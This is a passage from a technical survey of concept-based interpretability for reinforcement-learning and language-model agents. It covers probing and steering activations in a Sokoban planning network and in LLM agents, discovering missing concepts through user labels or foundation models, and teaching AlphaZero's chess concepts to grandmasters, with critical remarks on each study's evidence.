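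The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the grid. Each of its three layers has a *cell state* that stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move. The researchers trained the agent on 250 million steps of play.

They looked for two concepts, each with a value for every square:

- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
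- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both concepts can take the values up, down, left, right or never. They concern the agent's future trajectory, unlike "the switch is on" or "has touched the key". Two agents in the same state can have different values, because one may go left around a wall and the other right. The researchers could label a state only after the episode ended, by checking what the agent went on to do.

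#### What the probes found

The smallest probes received only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 weights. Larger ones received a three-by-three patch and had 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Because most squares have the value "never", they reported the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. Macro F1 measures missed and false detections for each of the five values and counts all five equally.

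As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the cell state. The cell-state probes scored far higher for both concepts in all three layers. The larger patch helped the baseline considerably but hardly helped the cell-state probes, which suggests the network stores information about a square's future at that square. A linear probe with 160 weights and no view of the rest of the board could not have searched for a route itself.

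The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In the researchers' examples, these paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra updates this allowed. The arrows moved to another route when the researchers blocked a planned one with a new wall. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed only in some levels.

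#### What happened when the researchers changed the plan

The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the tests and for a box in the other half. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for a direction to the start of the long route until the agent or the box had moved that way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level using the long route.

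There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The success rates, averaged over five trained or five random probes, were:

| Layer | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent uses both concepts. Simply disrupting the network could also make the agent abandon the short route, but the agent would then be less likely to finish the puzzle by the other route. The evidence is weakest for the box's path in the first layer. Results from the five random probes also varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so they give only a rough baseline.

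Much of the effect came from marking the short route as "never". Without it, the interventions worked less often, especially for the agent's own path. Overly strong vectors also worked less well, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range.

The result of another test is harder to explain as disruption. In another 200 levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor and makes the puzzle impossible. The agent solved none of these levels unless it had extra time before its first move. Adding the vector for entering the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels without the extra time.

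These results would support an explanation such as "the agent is walking around the box because it plans to push it left". It describes the agent's plan but not why the agent preferred that plan to another. Researchers would need a separate probe and intervention to show that the agent avoided a corner because boxes get stuck there. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

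### Explaining single neurons

Researchers can also start from one neuron and look for a concept that matches it. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that play Blackjack and Lunar Lander. They wrote simple concepts by hand, such as "the player's cards total 17", and combined them with "and", "or" and "not" into formulas of up to five concepts. They counted a neuron as active when its value was above zero and searched for the formula with the highest *Jaccard similarity*:

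J = states where both are true / states where at least one is true

In Lunar Lander, one neuron matched "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground". In Blackjack, neuron 28 matched "the player has 17 to 21" with a similarity of 0.92.

A high similarity means less when the formula is true most of the time. If a neuron and a formula are each true in 90% of states but otherwise unrelated, their similarity is 0.81/0.99, or about 0.82. Neuron 6 in the Blackjack network scored 0.89 for "the player does not have 9, 10 or 11", which is true of most hands. The search also tries many formulas and keeps the best, so some good matches will be coincidences. Running the same search on shuffled activations would show how good a match to expect by chance.

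Jiang and colleagues tested their interpretations by changing the state. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, the value of neuron 28 fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent took another card instead of stopping. This confirms that the neuron responds to the total, but changing the total also affects many other neurons, any of which could have changed the move.

A more direct test would keep the total at 20 and set only neuron 28 to zero. Its connection weights are 0.371 for stopping and 0.157 for taking a card, so this would reduce the advantage of stopping by 2.044 × (0.371 − 0.157), or about 0.44. The agent would change its move only if the original advantage of stopping was smaller than that.

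### Language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 read concepts from the activations of language models acting as agents. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses a separate linear probe to predict whether each proposition in a planning problem will be true after the next action. It tests the probes on a random 20% of the examples. If nearly identical states can appear in both the training and test sets, this test is easier than one on entirely new states.

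Okcu and colleagues kept all test states out of the training set. In their text version of DoorKey, linear probes on gpt-oss-20b detected whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open, each with 100% accuracy before the model reasoned and about 89% afterwards. But the prompt included whether the agent had the key, so the perfect score for that concept shows little more than that the model retained this information.

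In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a whole map from the same model's activations. On an 11-by-11 grid, a nonlinear probe identified what was in a cell 75.7% of the time and a linear probe 39.1%. A more powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself, so when the researchers decoded the agent's future moves, they compared probes of three sizes. The largest was not consistently the best, which suggests that the probes were not solving the maze themselves.

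The decoded maps might explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. But this figure needs a baseline. Two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so even an inaccurate map could make many wrong moves look right.

#### Attempts to change the decision

Edits to activations had less effect than one might expect from the probes' accuracy. Arghal and colleagues could change the action only by replacing activations in all layers at once. Sun and Kazakov's edits changed the output of a probe later in the network, but the agent still made the same tool call.

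Okcu and colleagues changed a model's activations by adding a direction associated with a particular action. The model then chose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing the activations for up to 12 words or word fragments with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases in the best layer. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that called its second choice correct changed its preferred action in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it had preferred the first. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in fewer than 10% of cases.

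Neither experiment tests whether the agent uses "has the key". The edited direction stood for an action, and the added sentence was an instruction about what to choose. A more direct test would reverse the encoded value of "has the key" while the agent stands at the locked door, and check whether the agent goes back for the key.

Studies of tool use also find information that agents do not fully use. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect when a model needs a tool, even when the model fails to act on that need. Starting the model's answer with text chosen according to the probe balanced accuracy and efficiency better than prompting alone. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses separate probes for whether a tool is necessary and whether the model will call one. Separating them helps because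 a probe that predicts the call may have detected the decision rather than a reason for it.

#### An edit that later steps use

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives a clear example of a language model using an encoded value. The researchers trained a model to read a series of moves in an abstract puzzle and write the state after each move. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They reversed this bit in the activations but left the written text unchanged.

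The model then applied the next move to the reversed bit in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. The edit had therefore changed the value the model used in its calculation, instead of just pushing the model toward a particular answer.

Shih and colleagues found no such evidence when they tested a common steering method, which adds an average activation vector for a task, on changing verbs to the past tense in one model and translating from English to Spanish in another. The vectors changed the models' answers, but they were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between activations with and without a proper demonstration of the task. When scaled down to that typical size, they had little effect. An edit like this can control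 a model's output without showing that the model normally produces its answer that way.

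## Finding and learning a concept the vocabulary lacks

A precondition search or a probe can test only concepts that somebody has already named. If the concept that matters is missing, the system has to detect that before it can learn the concept.

### Signs of a gap

The clearest sign that a concept is missing from the vocabulary is that the search for a missing precondition rules out every candidate. The system of Sreedharan and colleagues then signals that its list of concepts is incomplete. It also does this when it cannot prove that the foil costs more than the plan, even when it may use every concept at every step. In the earlier cost example from Sokoban-switch, the agent's plan costs 10 and the foil costs 32. Without a concept for the switch, low-cost and high-cost pushes could have the same description. The system could then guarantee only that the foil costs at least 5, which is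 less than the plan's 10.

The system can also miss a gap in its vocabulary if the search keeps an irrelevant concept by chance. It may then give a wrong explanation instead of asking for help. Kambhampati and colleagues warn of a similar mistake when a system interprets a user's behavior. If a user steers a robot around a wet patch of floor and the vocabulary has no word for "wet", the system may conclude that the user wants the robot to stay near the wall. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest always keeping some uncertainty about such conclusions.

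A system can also detect that the same action has different results in two states with the same concepts. Such a difference is harder to interpret because a missing concept may not be the cause.

### Three causes of the same conflict

Suppose a push works in one state of Sokoban-switch and ends the episode in another, although both states have the same concepts. There are three possible causes:

| Cause | Example | What further samples would show |
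|---|---|---|
| Missing state concept | Nobody listed "the switch is on", although the color of the cell shows it | The result is the same whenever the picture is the same |
| Missing fact about the past | The switch cell never changes color, so the result depends on earlier visits | The result can differ between identical pictures |
| Classifier error | The vocabulary includes "the switch is on", but the classifier misread the color | Correct labels remove the conflict |

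It makes sense to check the classifiers first. With 18 concepts, a user could label both states by answering 36 yes-or-no questions, or fewer if the system starts with the labels that have the lowest classifier confidence. If the corrected labels differ between the two states, the conflict is resolved.

More samples can show whether classifier errors are a likely cause of failures before the user labels anything. Suppose the classifier for "the switch is on" is wrong 1% of the time, and the switch is on in half of all states. Then the switch is off in about 1% of the states the classifier classifies as on. Classifier errors could explain pushes failing in 1 of 100 such states, but not in 40. This reasoning works less well for rare concepts, because many of their detections are false.

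The system can find out whether the missing concept is about the past by comparing different routes to the same picture. It has to play out each route rather than reload a saved game, because reloading would always give the same result. The game's memory contains the position of the switch even if the picture does not show it.

A robot's camera rarely produces the same picture twice, so developers could instead train one network to predict the action's result from the current picture and another to predict it from the whole history. If only the second network predicts new results well, the vocabulary probably lacks a fact about the past.

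### Asking the user

Kambhampati and colleagues propose that the system help the user find the missing word, for instance with a saliency map that highlights the relevant part of the state. In the Sokoban example, the system could show the player both boards with the switch cell highlighted and ask what is different.

Heat maps are poor explanations partly because nothing corrects a viewer who misreads them. They are less risky as hints about a missing concept, because the system can test the viewer's answer. If the player answers "the box is near a wall", the system can learn that concept, repeat the search, and find that it does not separate the pushes that work from those that fail.

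Highlighting part of an image cannot show an event that is already over. If the missing concept is about the past, the system could play two recordings that end with the same image and ask the user what happened in only one of them.

The new word still needs a classifier, which must be trained on labeled states. Labeling random states is inefficient when the concept is rare. If the concept is true in 5% of states, finding 100 positive examples takes about 2,000 labels.

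### Learning a concept from its causal links

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that uses concepts it already knows to find likely examples of a new one. Its users want to tell an agent what to avoid rather than get an explanation, but they too need a concept that the vocabulary lacks.

The agent plays a two-dimensional version of Minecraft on a seven-by-seven grid and has to place a ladder at a target. It can make the ladder from a plank, or it can fetch a broken ladder from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the vocabulary has no concept for being there. The user does know how this concept leads to others:

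```
in-storage-area → has-broken-ladder → has-ladder → ladder-at-target
```

If the system can already detect has-broken-ladder, it collects examples as follows:

1. The agent moves at random until has-broken-ladder changes from false to true. It must have been in the storage area just before, so that earlier state is a positive example.
2. The agent takes short random walks from such states, and the user labels the states it reaches. Many of these should be positive, because a concept usually stays true for a few steps.
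3. The user labels random states, most of which should be negative, because most concepts are rare.

A convolutional network then learns the concept from these examples.

If PRESCA knows only a later concept, such as has-ladder, it first has to learn the ones in between. To reduce the labeling this requires, the user takes 15 pictures per concept and draws a box around the part of each that shows the concept. PRESCA then labels pictures with a very similar region as positive and the least similar pictures as negative. Some of these automatic labels are wrong, so PRESCA does not use them for the concept the user asked for.

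| Concept known at the start | Labels from the user | Boxes from the user | Labels without the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| has-broken-ladder | 303 | 0 | (not applicable) |
| has-ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| ladder-at-target | 382 | 30 | 689 |

The researchers then trained the agent with a penalty for entering the storage area. It reached the goal on all ten maps without ever entering the area. An agent trained without the penalty always went in, because the researchers had added a reward for picking up the broken ladder.

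The final classifier needed 100 positive and 200 negative examples, so 303 labels is close to the minimum. But Soni and colleagues did not compare this with labeling random states, and their simulated user never made a mistake. A real user might also get the causal link wrong, for example by forgetting that broken ladders can turn up elsewhere.

Each PRESCA classifier takes one picture, so its concepts describe single states rather than trajectories. PRESCA could not learn "has touched the key" from pictures that look the same before and after the event. If a user wants the agent to visit a place at some point, Soni and colleagues suggest adding a memory proposition, a flag that becomes true on the first visit and stays true.

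Soni and colleagues compare their causal links to preconditions, which suggests a way to get positive examples of a missing concept without labeling them. If the vocabulary lacks a precondition for pushing, that concept must be true in every state where a push works, so each of those states is a positive example. However, a classifier trained only on these states and on failed pushes might learn only "a push works here", which is useless as an explanation. The user would still have to look at the examples and recognize something they have a word for.

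### Concepts proposed by a foundation model

A vision-language model can also propose the missing concepts. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave such a model pictures from human demonstrations, 6 of cleaning up a room and 10 of making juice. In their method, pix2pred, the model suggests predicates, often more than 100, such as "no objects on top of the table", and labels each one true or false in every picture. A search then adds one predicate at a time, choosing the one that most improves a planning score, and stops when the improvement becomes too small.

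The model also receives the previous picture, its earlier labels and the action in between. This could help it keep track of an object that has just gone out of view, but could also carry a mistake forward. The method assumes every object is visible in every state.

On a real Spot robot, pix2pred found a correct plan in all 15 tests of cleaning up and in 10 of 15 tests of making juice. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations succeeded in 11 of the cleaning tests and 5 of the juice tests. All of pix2pred's failures on the robot came from wrong labels during the test. In simulation, a version that used every proposed predicate, without the search, failed completely.

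UniPred, the system in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), relies less on the foundation model's labels. A language model proposes how each action changes a predicate, for example that picking up a toy makes "on the table" false. UniPred then trains a neural classifier on the demonstrations to fit this pattern, and the language model uses the classifier's training error to improve its next proposals. UniPred succeeded two to four times as often as methods that depend on a foundation model alone, and learned three to four times as fast as methods that use only data.

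Both systems select predicates because they help a planner, but a user may still misunderstand them. Pix2pred can choose between near-synonyms such as "next to" and "touching" based on which one the model labels more reliably and which helps more with planning. If it chooses "touching", a user may think the robot touched something it only stood beside.

In UniPred, a classifier can learn any property that changes in the right pattern. If a robot picks up only toys, "holding a toy" and "gripper closed" both become true when it picks one up and false when it puts it down. The planner would work equally well with either, but the user would get a wrong explanation if the gripper closed on nothing.

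A user may also want to ask about a concept that the planner doesn't need. Wang and colleagues point out that a toy's color doesn't affect whether the table is ready for wiping, but a user may still ask why the robot left the red toy until last. To test an invented concept, developers could compare the classifier's labels with labels from people who know only the concept's name.

### Finding the concept before the name

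Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, find useful features first and name them afterwards. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's activations with a few features from a large set. They then compare a black-box classifier with one that uses only the features selected so far. In the examples where the two differ most, they look for features in the regions that the black box uses and the other classifier overlooks. Each candidate feature j gets a score:

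score = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

Here cⱼ lists how strongly the feature is active in each example, and R is the part of the black box's output that the selected features do not explain. Each round adds the feature with the highest score to the set.

Stammer and colleagues tested this on image and text classification. To apply the idea to an agent, developers could compare its policy with one that receives only the user's concepts, and look for missing concepts in the states where the two policies choose different actions.

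Only a few dozen features need names at the end, so a program can test each one carefully, for example by editing an image to see whether the feature responds to color or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Sometimes no user can supply the missing word because people do not have the concept. Kambhampati and colleagues expect this problem with systems that outperform humans, and suggest that these systems could teach people new concepts the way tutoring software does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with the chess program AlphaZero.

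They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with a worse one. They looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the worse continuation. (If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) These concepts therefore describe planned sequences of moves rather than single positions.

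The researchers then applied two filters:

- **Can another player learn it?** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new ones. This version had to start out choosing the final version's move in less than 20% of the positions. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

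Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts passed both filters. A concept counts as "new" if it fits AlphaZero's games better than the sample of human games, so a grandmaster might already know a "new" idea that rarely comes up in play.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

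| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this error looks too small. An average of 0.85 across eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

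The study also had no control group for the grandmasters. They may have learned to look for surprising moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, or the later puzzles may have been easier. The researchers did run a control on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar control for people would be a group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

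The method does not name or describe the concepts it finds. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term goals, but acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. An explanation system could invent a name for such a concept and teach its meaning through the examples, but the user would have to study them before the explanation made sense.

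Even when people have a concept, it may not match what the network uses. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may have discarded facts the network no longer needed.

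### When a missing concept makes known ones conflict

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study how a missing concept can distort the relationship between known ones. Someone who thinks of the Earth as flat expects that moving toward the North Pole always means moving away from the South Pole. But a traveler who goes deep below the surface can get closer to both. This seems contradictory to the person until they learn the concept of depth.

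To detect this, the researchers compare two known concepts with a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in the network. Let Z be the similarity between the known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be each one's similarity to the feature. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂)

In the example, the two distances normally move in opposite directions, so Z is negative. Greater depth shortens both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. The similarity measure gives more weight to activation directions that strongly affect a black-box model's prediction when the model is undecided. An ordinary measure of the angle between directions did not reliably detect frustration.

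In 600 synthetic datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them. The accuracy of black-box models did not differ significantly between the two cases, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder.

The researchers also tested two real tasks, recognizing sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was its intensity. Adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the known ones in both tasks (p = 0.0488 each).

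This is weak evidence that the measure could find an unknown gap. The researchers chose concepts they already knew to be in conflict, and the ten training runs behind each p-value shared most of their data. Neither task involved an agent that makes a sequence of decisions.

The result still matters for bottleneck policies, because retraining the predictor with a new concept can change how it represents the old ones. Developers should therefore retest the old concepts too.
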